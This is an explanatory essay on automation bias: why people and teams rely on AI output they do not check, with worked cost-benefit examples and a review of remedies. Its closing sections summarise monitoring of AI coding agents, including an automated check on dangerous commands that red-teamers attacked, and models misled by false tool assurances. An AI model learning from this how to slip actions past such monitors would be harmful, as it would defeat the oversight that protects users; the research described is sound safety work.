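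The company was also unusually favourable to AI. Its staff had unlimited access to the tools, and its leaders encouraged them to experiment. Elsewhere, people seem to review AI code unevenly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review, and another, of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI code than for human code. Both findings can be true if reviewers ignore some AI contributions and examine others at length, a difference that an overall average would hide.

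### AI researchers' own code and papers

The people who build the most advanced models also rely heavily on them. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each attribute at least 75 per cent of their new code to AI. Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do this without understanding the result.

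Some researchers say they now check little of what AI writes for them. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and warned that researchers are coming to depend on models "even to perceive the world". A colleague who posts under the name roon wrote that there was no choice but to have another copy of the model read the first one's output. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

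In the 2020 study of data scientists, most people who misread the charts thought they understood them, whereas Selsam and the others know what they are not reading. Their remarks are direct evidence that some practitioners rely on output they admit they do not understand, though a few quotations cannot show how many do. The remarks also do not establish automation bias, because a researcher who lets one model check another may be neglecting a better check or may have none that is fast enough to be useful.

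To supplement quotations, Bodkin and colleagues analysed public code from leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. As the amount of code increased, human reviewers left fewer comments per line. The rate was far lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. Like the silent approvals at the software company, a lack of comments is only a rough sign of inattention. The rate would also fall if AI used more lines to do the same job. The labs' internal code, where a mistake could affect a new model, is not public, so the analysis does not cover it.

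Writing raises the same problem as code. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) in which people who relied on a language model to write essays remembered less of the text and felt less ownership of it. An author who barely remembers a paragraph would struggle to notice that it misstates a result.

Invented references have even appeared in papers accepted at AI conferences. These are clearer evidence of a missing check than an approved command or an uncommented pull request, because a single search would show that the cited work does not exist. If an invented reference is published, either no author or reviewer did that search, or someone did and ignored the result. But a garbled title or a wrong co-author can also come from a person's typing or from reference software, so anyone counting invented references has to separate works that do not exist from real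 works cited incorrectly. An invented reference also does not show whether the author believed the AI or pasted in the list without reading it.

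## Why do people rely on output they cannot explain, and when is that reasonable?

An author who publishes a reference that an AI invented may have been busy with something else, decided that looking it up was not worth a minute, or believed that the AI would get it right. Researchers have proposed all three as causes of automation bias. They also suggest that people take a tool's popularity as proof of its quality, or feel that the machine is responsible for the result. Several causes can affect one person at once, but separating them is useful because people who decide that a check is not worth the time are sometimes right.

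### Attention that goes elsewhere

In their review of earlier experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that automation bias and complacency depend on similar processes, in which attention is central. Complacency means watching an automated system less closely than one should. It appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

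On this view, people can come to rely on a machine without ever deciding to trust it. A code reviewer with twice as many pull requests as last year spends the most time on those that seem most urgent, and a change that has already passed an automated review may never seem urgent.

The theory does not explain some results. Students who had the aid in Skitka's simulator steered no better than those without it, though they should have if the aid had freed attention for the joystick. The data scientists in the 2020 notebook study had no competing task but missed three-quarters of the hidden faults.

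### The effort of checking and of objecting

People may also rely on output they cannot explain because checking it takes effort, which they avoid when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants had to find the right exit from a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. When the AI gave only a suggestion, people accepted more wrong exits in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10, which are easier to solve without help.

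Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. They accepted fewer wrong exits in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not detectably fewer in the smaller ones. Others got the route as written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which are much more tedious to follow, and accepted more wrong exits than people who saw it highlighted. In a separate study, people accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer paid more.

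Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice. Their results show that people respond to the effort and reward of checking, but not that they weigh the two consciously or well.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, and varied how much effort it took to object to the AI's answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite the experiment in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on advanced AI prepared with help from more than 100 experts.

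Each worker saw ten tables and, for each one, had to mark a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" as correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers.) The researchers had written the statements themselves. The first three were all correct for some workers and all incorrect for others. Only the remaining seven, four of which were incorrect, counted towards the results.

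Half the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked a statement as incorrect, while the others only had to click. Those who had to type accepted more wrong figures, as the effort theory predicts, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for those who only clicked, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

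Invented numbers show how the two effects can cancel out. Suppose that the typing requirement makes people miss an extra 3 per cent of the four wrong figures but reject 4 per cent fewer of the three right ones:

$$4 \times 0.03 = 0.12 \text{ more misses}, \qquad 3 \times 0.04 = 0.12 \text{ fewer needless objections}$$

The total number of mistakes stays the same.

Objections may have fallen partly because some workers checked the output and found no error, as well as through laziness. A worker who suspects the figure 533 is wrong, searches the table for the right one and arrives at 533 again will drop the objection. The extra work could therefore have weeded out bad objections while also discouraging some good ones.

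Offering half the workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top 10 per cent made no clear difference in this experiment. The bonus had an expected value of 7.5 pence for an average worker, or less than a penny per table. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small, or that people were already doing their best and the task was hard.

Low stakes could also explain some of the automation bias in other experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares 14 studies by who took part and whether the task resembled their own work.

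| Participants and task | Studies that found automation bias | Studies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it | 5 | 0 |
| Experts on a task unlike their real work | 2 | 0 |
| Experts on a task like their real work | 3, with much weaker evidence | 4 |

The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. But the online workers lacked both knowledge and a stake, so it is unclear from the comparison which mattered. Low stakes also cannot fully explain why people follow wrong advice, because the radiologists and pathologists in earlier experiments followed some of it while doing a version of their daily work.

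### What people believe about the machine

People may also rely on a machine because they think it is more accurate than they are. A week before the task, Beck and colleagues asked 1,230 of the workers about their attitudes to AI and automation. Workers who liked AI more let more errors through and were less accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

This is a correlation, and the task favoured sceptics. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so a worker who rejected them all would have scored 57 per cent, and one who accepted them all would have scored 43 per cent. With a more reliable AI, the sceptics might have lost their advantage.

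Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do, so they may miss errors when they evaluate their own systems. That would be a serious problem, but the experiment did not include any AI researchers.

The workers' opinion of this particular AI seems to have mattered less. People who saw three wrong figures at the start treated the other seven much as everyone else did. They may have arrived with firm opinions that three examples could not change, or they may not have noticed the early errors.

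The evidence that popularity increases trust is weaker. Some participants in the 2020 study trusted a tool because it was widely used, but the study did not vary how popular the tools seemed. Popularity can mislead when people copy one another. If ten people test a tool and ten thousand then adopt it because others have, the later users add very little to what the first ten learned.

Skitka's students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. However, they said so after the task, when a student who had done badly might have wanted an excuse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, and leaving a machine's answer in place may feel like inaction. But responsibility can also discourage people from relying on a machine. It cannot share the blame for a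 bad decision, so someone who expects to be blamed may prefer their own judgement.

### When is a check worth its cost?

Checking takes effort, so skipping it is not always a mistake. A simple rule makes this trade-off explicit. Let $p$ be the chance that an output is wrong, $L$ the loss from an uncaught error, $c$ the effort a check takes, and $d$ the chance that a check finds an existing error.

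A person who does not check has an expected loss of $pL$. One who checks pays $c$ for certain, and still suffers the loss whenever there is an error that the check misses, which happens with probability $p(1-d)$. Checking is cheaper on average if

$$c + p(1-d)L < pL, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose that a data scientist has a chart that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. An undetected error would cost her 600 minutes of rework, and a check takes 10 minutes. If the check finds 90 per cent of errors, it saves an average of

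$$0.05 \times 0.9 \times 600 = 27 \text{ minutes}$$

This is well worth 10 minutes. If the check finds only 20 per cent of errors, it saves 6 minutes on average, a net loss of 4. The check breaks even if it finds one error in three.

The rule is an illustration with invented numbers, and people are unlikely to calculate like this. The maze studies broadly support it, since people checked more when checking was easier or paid better, but the studies did not test the formula.

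Even so, the rule separates some cases clearly. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning could have checked the other indicators in seconds, and a mistake could have put an aircraft at risk, so not checking was an error under almost any plausible estimates. A developer who skips a 10-minute review of a button's colour is probably making a sensible choice.

#### What the rule leaves out

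The most important omission is that the loss often falls on somebody else. Suppose that the faulty chart costs the data scientist only 30 minutes of embarrassment and repair, while bank customers bear the other 570. A check that finds 90 per cent of errors then saves her

$$0.05 \times 0.9 \times 30 = 1.35 \text{ minutes}$$

She has no selfish reason to spend 10 minutes on the check, although it would save everyone a combined 27 minutes. Paying closer attention or understanding the chart better would not change her incentive.

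The rule also assumes that a check never raises a false alarm. Let $f$ be the chance that a check leads someone to reject a correct output, and $F$ the loss when that happens. Checking then pays only if

$$p \times d \times L > c + (1-p) \times f \times F$$

If rejecting a good chart wastes an hour, and the check rejects 10 per cent of good charts, the right-hand side rises from 10 minutes to 15.7. A check that finds 90 per cent of errors is still worthwhile. If the check rejects 30 per cent of good charts, the right-hand side rises to 27.1 minutes, and even a check that finds 90 per cent of errors is no longer worthwhile.

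Finally, the rule applies to one output at a time, so it leaves out what people learn by checking. Someone who never checks won't find out how often the tool is wrong, which they need to know to decide whether to check.

### How poor understanding makes checking look pointless

The data scientist in the example may find most errors in a 10-minute check if she understands the chart and the data. Without that understanding, she may find few errors in the same time, so by the rule she has little reason to check.

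The annotation experiment shows how much people's ability to catch errors can depend on their knowledge. Of the errors Beck and colleagues planted, workers caught 82 per cent of simple slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, they caught only 31 per cent, even though the rules were on the screen.

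These rates can stand in roughly for $d$ in the invented example, where the expected loss without a check is 30 minutes:

| Kind of error | Share caught | Minutes saved by a 10-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped digits and similar slips | 82% | 24.6 |
| Right figure for the wrong year or category | 77% | 23.1 |
| Figure that breaks the rules | 31% | 9.3 |

Checking for figures that break the rules is not quite worthwhile. This is a rough estimate because some workers may not have looked properly, and a careful check might catch a larger share than they did.

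A lack of knowledge does not always make people accept a machine's output. The AI's figure for one company's table was correct, but workers needed to know about two ways of reporting emissions from electricity to see why, and 79 per cent of them rejected it.

This helps explain how someone can rely on a tool they admit they do not understand without being lazy or gullible. They may have concluded, correctly, that they would not recognize a mistake. If urged to check, they would spend 10 minutes each time and prevent few errors.

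Their choice can still be short-sighted. Suppose the data scientist could raise the share of errors she finds from 20 to 90 per cent by spending five hours learning how the tool works. Each check would then save her 17 minutes more than it takes, so she would recover the five hours after 18 charts, even though the time saved on any single chart would not justify the learning.

People who overestimate $d$ have a different problem. They check, find nothing, and feel reassured. The chance that an output is still wrong after it passes a check is

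$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

With the same 5 per cent error rate, a check that finds 90 per cent of errors reduces the risk to about 0.5 per cent, while one that finds 20 per cent reduces it only to about 4 per cent. The participant in the 2020 study who compared average ages used the weaker kind of check.

### Depending on what nobody can inspect

People constantly rely on things they cannot check, from medicines to bridges. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig called this epistemic dependence and argued that it is often rational. A person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think somebody else has the evidence. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. Anyone who believed only what they had verified personally would have to give up most of science.

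If Hardwig is right, a data scientist can use SHAP without following the proof behind it, as long as she has good reason to think that competent people have followed it. But his argument depends on some person or group having the evidence. With a large trained model, there may be nobody who can say why it gave a particular answer.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) addresses a similar problem with computer simulations. It uses Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a process is opaque to a person who does not know every element that bears on whether to believe the result. Some simulations are opaque to everyone because they take more steps than anyone could examine. If a justified belief required surveying every step, nobody would be justified in believing their results.

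Durán and Formanek reject that requirement. In their view, which they call computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process. Since nobody can establish this by inspecting each step, the grounds for it have to come from outside the simulation. They name four sources:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program does its calculations correctly and whether its results match the world;
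- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result survives changes to the model's assumptions;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the knowledge of experts.

They write about simulations, but say that much of the argument also applies to other uses of computers when there are suitable ways to establish reliability. The director at the e-commerce company who proposed a pilot had something similar in mind.

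Reliability depends on the task. SHAP may be reliable at dividing a prediction among the input features but not at revealing faulty data. A process that is reliable on average can also do poorly on a particular case. The cell detector in the pathology study did far better on some images than on others, so its average accuracy would have been a bad guide to its accuracy on a single image.

The argument gives no support to relying on a tool whose reliability nobody knows. A team that has just trained a model, or switched to a new version of a coding agent, may have little history to go on. A record can also take a long time to build. Suppose that someone wants to be 95 per cent confident that a tool is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time, and that they can recognize every error. They need to see 59 outputs in a row without finding one, because

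$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$$

If people recognize only 20 per cent of errors, and a tool is wrong 5 per cent of the time, they will notice an error only about once in 100 outputs. They would then need to see about 300 outputs without noticing an error to have the same confidence. Understanding a tool poorly therefore makes it harder both to catch errors and to learn how common they are. Even 300 may be too few, because the calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that the tool stays the same.

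### Good advice that people reject

People can also rely on machines too little. Beck and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and others (2015), in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it did better than humans overall. This is called algorithm aversion, and it can be as harmful as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

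Their own study compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. The public sample came from the nine-country survey on national security. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. In some rounds, they received no advice.

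The researchers looked for automation bias and algorithm aversion in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

| Share of rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change their answer when the advice was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. In the published figures, cadets rejected good advice 229 times and accepted bad advice 20 times.

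However, the 229 probably include many rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and about four in nine came with AI advice. That makes about 524 easier rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the analysis, so the analysis seems to include all of them.

A rough correction is possible. The AI was right in about half of the 516 rounds, or 258. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in practice. If their first answers were equally good later, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of the 258 rounds. The number of real rejections would then be

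$$229 - 199 = 30$$

The estimate is crude and very sensitive to its assumptions, but it suggests that cadets rejected good advice far less than eleven times as often as they accepted bad advice. Good advice also contradicted cadets less often than bad advice did, because their first answers were usually right. Under the same assumptions, cadets rejected about half of the good advice that contradicted them and accepted about a tenth of the bad.

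Rejecting the advice may have been reasonable. The AI was right only half the time on a question with two possible answers, so its advice was on average no more accurate than a coin toss. The cadets did not know this, and some had heard that the AI had been tested extensively. Still, those who trusted their own eyes were relying on something more accurate than the AI.

The results for the public are also hard to interpret because many of these participants may have had little evidence of their own to neglect. In untimed practice rounds, they identified 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, about what they would have got by guessing. But Kahn and colleagues still found a gap between the public and the cadets after adjusting for practice scores. When the AI was wrong, the predicted chance of following it was 18.2 per cent for a member of the public and 8.3 per cent for a cadet.

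The suggested explanation for the gap is military training, which includes lessons on AI. The study cannot establish this, because the cadets also differed from the public in other ways and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did.

In this study, unlike in the annotation experiment, people's beliefs about AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1 per cent) as for an AI (6.5 per cent), so they do not seem to have trusted the AI more. They changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). Durán and Formanek would count testing as a good reason for this difference.

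### Why counting only wrong acceptances misleads

A person who rejects everything an AI produces would score perfectly on a measure that counts only wrong acceptances, however much good advice they reject. Vasconcelos and colleagues call the failure to accept a correct output underreliance, and a fair assessment has to count it too.

Two hypothetical reviewers, a sceptic and an enthusiast, each check 700 outputs from an AI that is wrong four times in seven, as in the annotation experiment, and then 700 from one that is wrong one time in 20. The sceptic accepts 25 per cent of wrong outputs and rejects 30 per cent of right ones, while the enthusiast accepts 35 per cent of wrong outputs and rejects 20 per cent of right ones.

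| | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, 400 of 700 outputs wrong | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Enthusiast, 400 of 700 outputs wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Sceptic, 35 of 700 outputs wrong | 9 | 200 | 208 |
| Enthusiast, 35 of 700 outputs wrong | 12 | 133 | 145 |

The sceptic accepts fewer wrong outputs from both AIs, but makes more mistakes overall with the reliable one. An experiment with many planted errors can therefore make scepticism look better than it would be in daily work, where a good tool may rarely fail.

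The total number of mistakes can also mislead, because the two kinds are rarely equally serious. With the reliable AI, the sceptic avoids 3.5 wrong acceptances (before rounding) but makes 66.5 more needless rejections, or 19 for each wrong acceptance avoided. That trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong acceptance puts a faulty loan model into use at a bank and a needless rejection takes up half an hour of an analyst's time, but not if the error is a misspelt label on a chart.

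## What reduces automation bias among practitioners?

Some remedies for automation bias have worked in experiments, but researchers have tested very few on people who build machine-learning systems. Most participants were students or online workers with a few minutes' practice at an unfamiliar task. Telling participants to check the machine's output did little, while changing when and how they checked it sometimes did more. Developers can also hand some checks to another machine, which does not tire but may miss some kinds of error.

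Under the checking rule, a remedy can make a missed error have worse consequences for the person who missed it, help each check find more errors, or make checking easier.

### Making people answer for their accuracy

People who know they will have to justify a decision have more to lose from a mistake. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested in 2000 whether this makes them more careful with an automated aid. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), a master's thesis that reviews this research, reports that people who were accountable for their performance made fewer omission and commission errors.

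*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar test with 52 students in a simulated combat task. An aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time helped them identify targets. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but not among those who were accountable. With roughly 13 students in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

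Accountability did not clearly help professionals. Mosier and colleagues also varied accountability among airline pilots in a simulated cockpit, and it made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, whatever the researchers had told them. Feeling accountable may have made them check, or conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Professional pilots may also already feel so accountable that a researcher can add little, and the same could be true of an engineer whose name is on every change to the code.

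Wilkins points out that in earlier studies an authority figure was in the room, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The thesis also cites a review that found accountability works best when people learn of it before they decide and do not know what their audience wants to hear. A data scientist usually knows what her audience wants, and if her manager hopes to launch on Friday, having to justify herself may only lead her to argue better for launching.

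Accountability requires little beyond the time people spend justifying themselves, but the fear of blame can make them reject good advice. None of these studies tested practitioners.

### Adding a second person

Skitka and her colleagues also tested whether working with a partner reduces automation bias. They had 48 students work alone and 96 in pairs, in the same kind of simulator as before. The automated aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped watch the gauges and also did multiplication problems.

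The second person made no detectable difference to either kind of error. Across the whole experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 per cent. If two people each miss 31 per cent and their lapses are independent, both will miss the same event only

$$0.31 \times 0.31 \approx 10 \text{ per cent}$$

of the time, which is about 0.6 events out of six. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected such a large improvement, so the students were not acting as independent checkers.

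One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The students in each pair also shared a screen and an aid, so a missing alert could mislead both of them. A parallel NASA study also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, although it had no solo pilots for comparison.

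Code review takes a second person's time, and reviewers at the software company that doubled its output could not keep up. The reviewer also often sees the same passing tests as the author. A more independent reviewer of a machine-learning model could start from the raw data, without seeing the first person's charts or conclusions. This would take longer, and the crew experiment did not test it.

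### Training and warnings

The same experiment compared three sets of instructions.

| What the students learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it every time | 3.31 |
| They must check it every time, because people tend to over-rely on such aids and make two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the last group did significantly better than the others. Learning about automation bias cut the share of wrong instructions that students followed from 64 to 43 per cent, but it did not help them notice events the aid missed. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, which made no difference.

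The lesson helped people with wrong instructions but not with problems the aid missed, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives them an occasion to remember their training, whereas nothing happens on the screen when the aid misses a problem. The "Verify" label appeared on both right and wrong instructions, so it didn't show which ones needed checking. A standing notice that an AI can make mistakes has the same weakness.

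Longer training is not necessarily more effective. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a 20-hour course, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The students' lesson was much shorter, but it dealt specifically with automation bias and came just before the task. Neither study shows whether training still works months later.

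The wording of a warning can matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute gave people the error rate of an AI in a medical task, framed either as accuracy (such as "right nine times in ten") or as risk (such as "wrong one time in ten"). The risk framing protected people better from the AI's mistakes. Rewording a warning is easy, though a frightening one could make people reject a good tool. The experiment did not test practitioners.

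### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the best-known test, a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca of Harvard and her colleagues. The researchers showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, and it identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

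Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table combines the results for these three forcing steps and shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
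| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 41 points when people saw them immediately, and the forcing steps recovered 19 of those points. People still did much better without AI on the questions it got wrong. Overall accuracy was the same with and without forcing, so the benefit there was too small, or too rare, to show up in the total.

The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment also does not show that deciding first is what helps. Waiting half a minute may work just as well.

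Buçinca told Communications of the ACM that participants disliked the forcing steps. They rated systems with these steps as more complex, but were only slightly less willing to use them often (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5). People who already enjoyed thinking hard benefited most. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist in Milan, says people usually abandon demanding systems in routine work, even when the demands improve their decisions.

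#### Later tests disagree

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias in psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. *Who Does What*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that some research has found forcing can make automation bias worse.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on AI-written plans, which coding agents also produce. They gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI supplied a plan and a draft. Before seeing the draft, some answered questions about what the plan assumed, some considered how changing a step would alter the result, some did both, and a comparison group did neither.

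The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task feel harder. Doing both exercises appeared ineffective or even harmful. Users thought the exercise about changing a step was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two based on user feedback would have picked the less effective one.

Deciding on an answer before seeing the AI's can require a developer to write the code herself, which defeats the purpose of asking an AI. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests a less demanding version for code review, in which the reviewer names the most likely failure before seeing the test results. It also warns that adding such a step without relaxing an impossible deadline may leave less time to think about the most serious cases. The paper did not test these proposals on reviewers.

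*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes a stricter design that blocks AI-written code until a novice programmer has explained how it works. An experienced developer who approves dozens of changes a day would soon tire of explaining each one.

### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

In the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations helped when they made checking much easier than doing the task. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies of whether people think harder when they get only part of an explanation and must work out the rest. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In the other, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and fewer still with full explanations.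 Giving the full explanation therefore seems better when people can check it quickly.

In programming, an AI can support a claim with code that someone can run. If it reports that a function crashes on an empty list, it can include the one line that triggers the crash. A paragraph explaining why the function is probably unsafe takes longer to assess and may persuade people even if it is wrong.

*AI Watchdog* cites a study of data analysis in which the AI split the job into smaller goals and stated its assumptions, and users could edit both. This made them better able to check and steer the result. Data analysis is closer to practitioners' work than a maze is, but breaking up a task does not always make a tool easier to use, and the interactive tools that Kaur and colleagues gave practitioners did not help.

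### Checks designed for machine learning

Three further checks suit people who build models. Researchers have used versions of all three to study tools or people, but the trials described so far do not show that any of them reduces automation bias in working teams.

A company could test how well its own reviews catch errors by planting a known fault. Someone outside the review secretly damages a copy of the data, for example by changing the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, and records whether the team notices. Kaur and colleagues did this to measure how well data scientists use tools.

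Suppose that a team finds 12 of 20 planted faults, or 60 per cent, along with 6 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the data contained about

$$\frac{6}{0.6} = 10$$

real faults, and the team has missed four. The estimate is rough, because with only 20 planted faults the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. It will also be too optimistic if the planted faults are more obvious than real ones. The main costs are the reviewers' time and the risk that somebody forgets to remove a fault before launch.

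A practitioner can test her explanations by running the explanation tool on a scrambled model. She shuffles the income column so that incomes no longer match the right people, retrains the model, and draws the charts again. Any pattern in the new charts is an accident. If she can explain these charts as easily as the real ones, her explanations are not evidence that the model has learned something.

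A practitioner can test a chart more strictly by asking a colleague to hide it among 19 others made from scrambled data. Someone who cannot tell them apart has a 1-in-20 chance of picking the real one. This mostly requires computing time, which is small for census data and large for a language model.

This check would not expose the spike at age 38, however. The spike would vanish when the incomes were shuffled, which would correctly show that the pattern was in the data, but not that it was there by mistake.

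Before opening a chart, a practitioner can write down what she expects to see and what would make her doubt the model. If she has written that income should rise smoothly until about age 50, a spike at 38 contradicts her prediction, and she can't easily claim afterwards that it makes sense. The experts in the *Titanic* study formed hypotheses before looking at charts, but they differed from the novices in many other ways, so the study does not show that the habit helped.

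Writing down a prediction takes a few minutes. It can lead a practitioner to discard a true finding if she treats every surprising result as an error. A result that differs from the prediction should prompt her to check the data before she decides whether to reject it.

### Proof checkers for AI-written mathematics

In mathematics, a program can now do much of the checking. A human or AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check does not become less reliable when the proof is long or the argument is fluent.

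On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. That is about 325 papers, which leaves nearly 400 that somebody has to read or take on trust.

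A proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, so a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Reading that statement and its definitions is usually much quicker than reading the whole proof, so the person is more likely to find an error. The main extra work is translating the argument into the formal language, which AI can increasingly do.

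Data scientists can rarely use this method, because nobody can write "the age curve is sensible" as a theorem. They can automate narrower checks, such as an alert when one age is twice as common as the ages on either side. That alert would have caught the spike at 38, but only if somebody had thought of it in advance.

### Manual approval against an automated check

Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is the most direct comparison of people and a machine doing the same check. Its participants were professional testers, who are closer to practitioners than the participants in most trials. Anthropic reports the totals and how often the testers and the automated check disagreed. Subtraction then gives how often both caught a command and how often both missed it.

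| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a command had to get past both a person and the automated check, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 per cent, about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone.

The testers also did worse than usual on the 116 commands that the machine missed. They refused 13.6 per cent of all the commands, so they would have refused about 16 of these if the two checks had been independent, but they refused only 6. These commands may have looked less dangerous to both the testers and the machine. As with the two-person crews, a second check adds little if it misses the same things as the first.

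The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not measure how much blocking harmless ones disrupts work. At one company that uses the automated check, about 10 per cent of sessions included a block, but Anthropic does not say how many of these blocks were needless. Users of the automated mode at business customers completed about 25 per cent more pull requests, which suggests that the blocks do not severely slow work, though busier developers may have been more likely to switch it on.

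Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the check with synthetic examples. The share of attacks the check missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may work better than reviewing everything, because a person who sees two requests a day has less reason to click through them by habit. The experiment did not test requests that infrequent.

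### Language models that trust their tools

An automated checker can itself show something like automation bias. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find security faults in code with help from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. They used 916 pairs of functions, each a faulty version and its repair, and ran 16,572 audits across 11 model configurations.

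The researchers sometimes added a false note to the analyser's output. A false assurance might be that the code checks a number before using it, when the fault is that it doesn't. A false alarm might be that the repaired version lacks this check. The models were given the code, so they could have detected either kind of false note.

False assurances lowered the detection of real faults by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because a model tended to respond to an alarm by looking for the supposedly missing check and finding it. An assurance did not prompt this search. Assurances are therefore the more dangerous input when one program's output feeds another.

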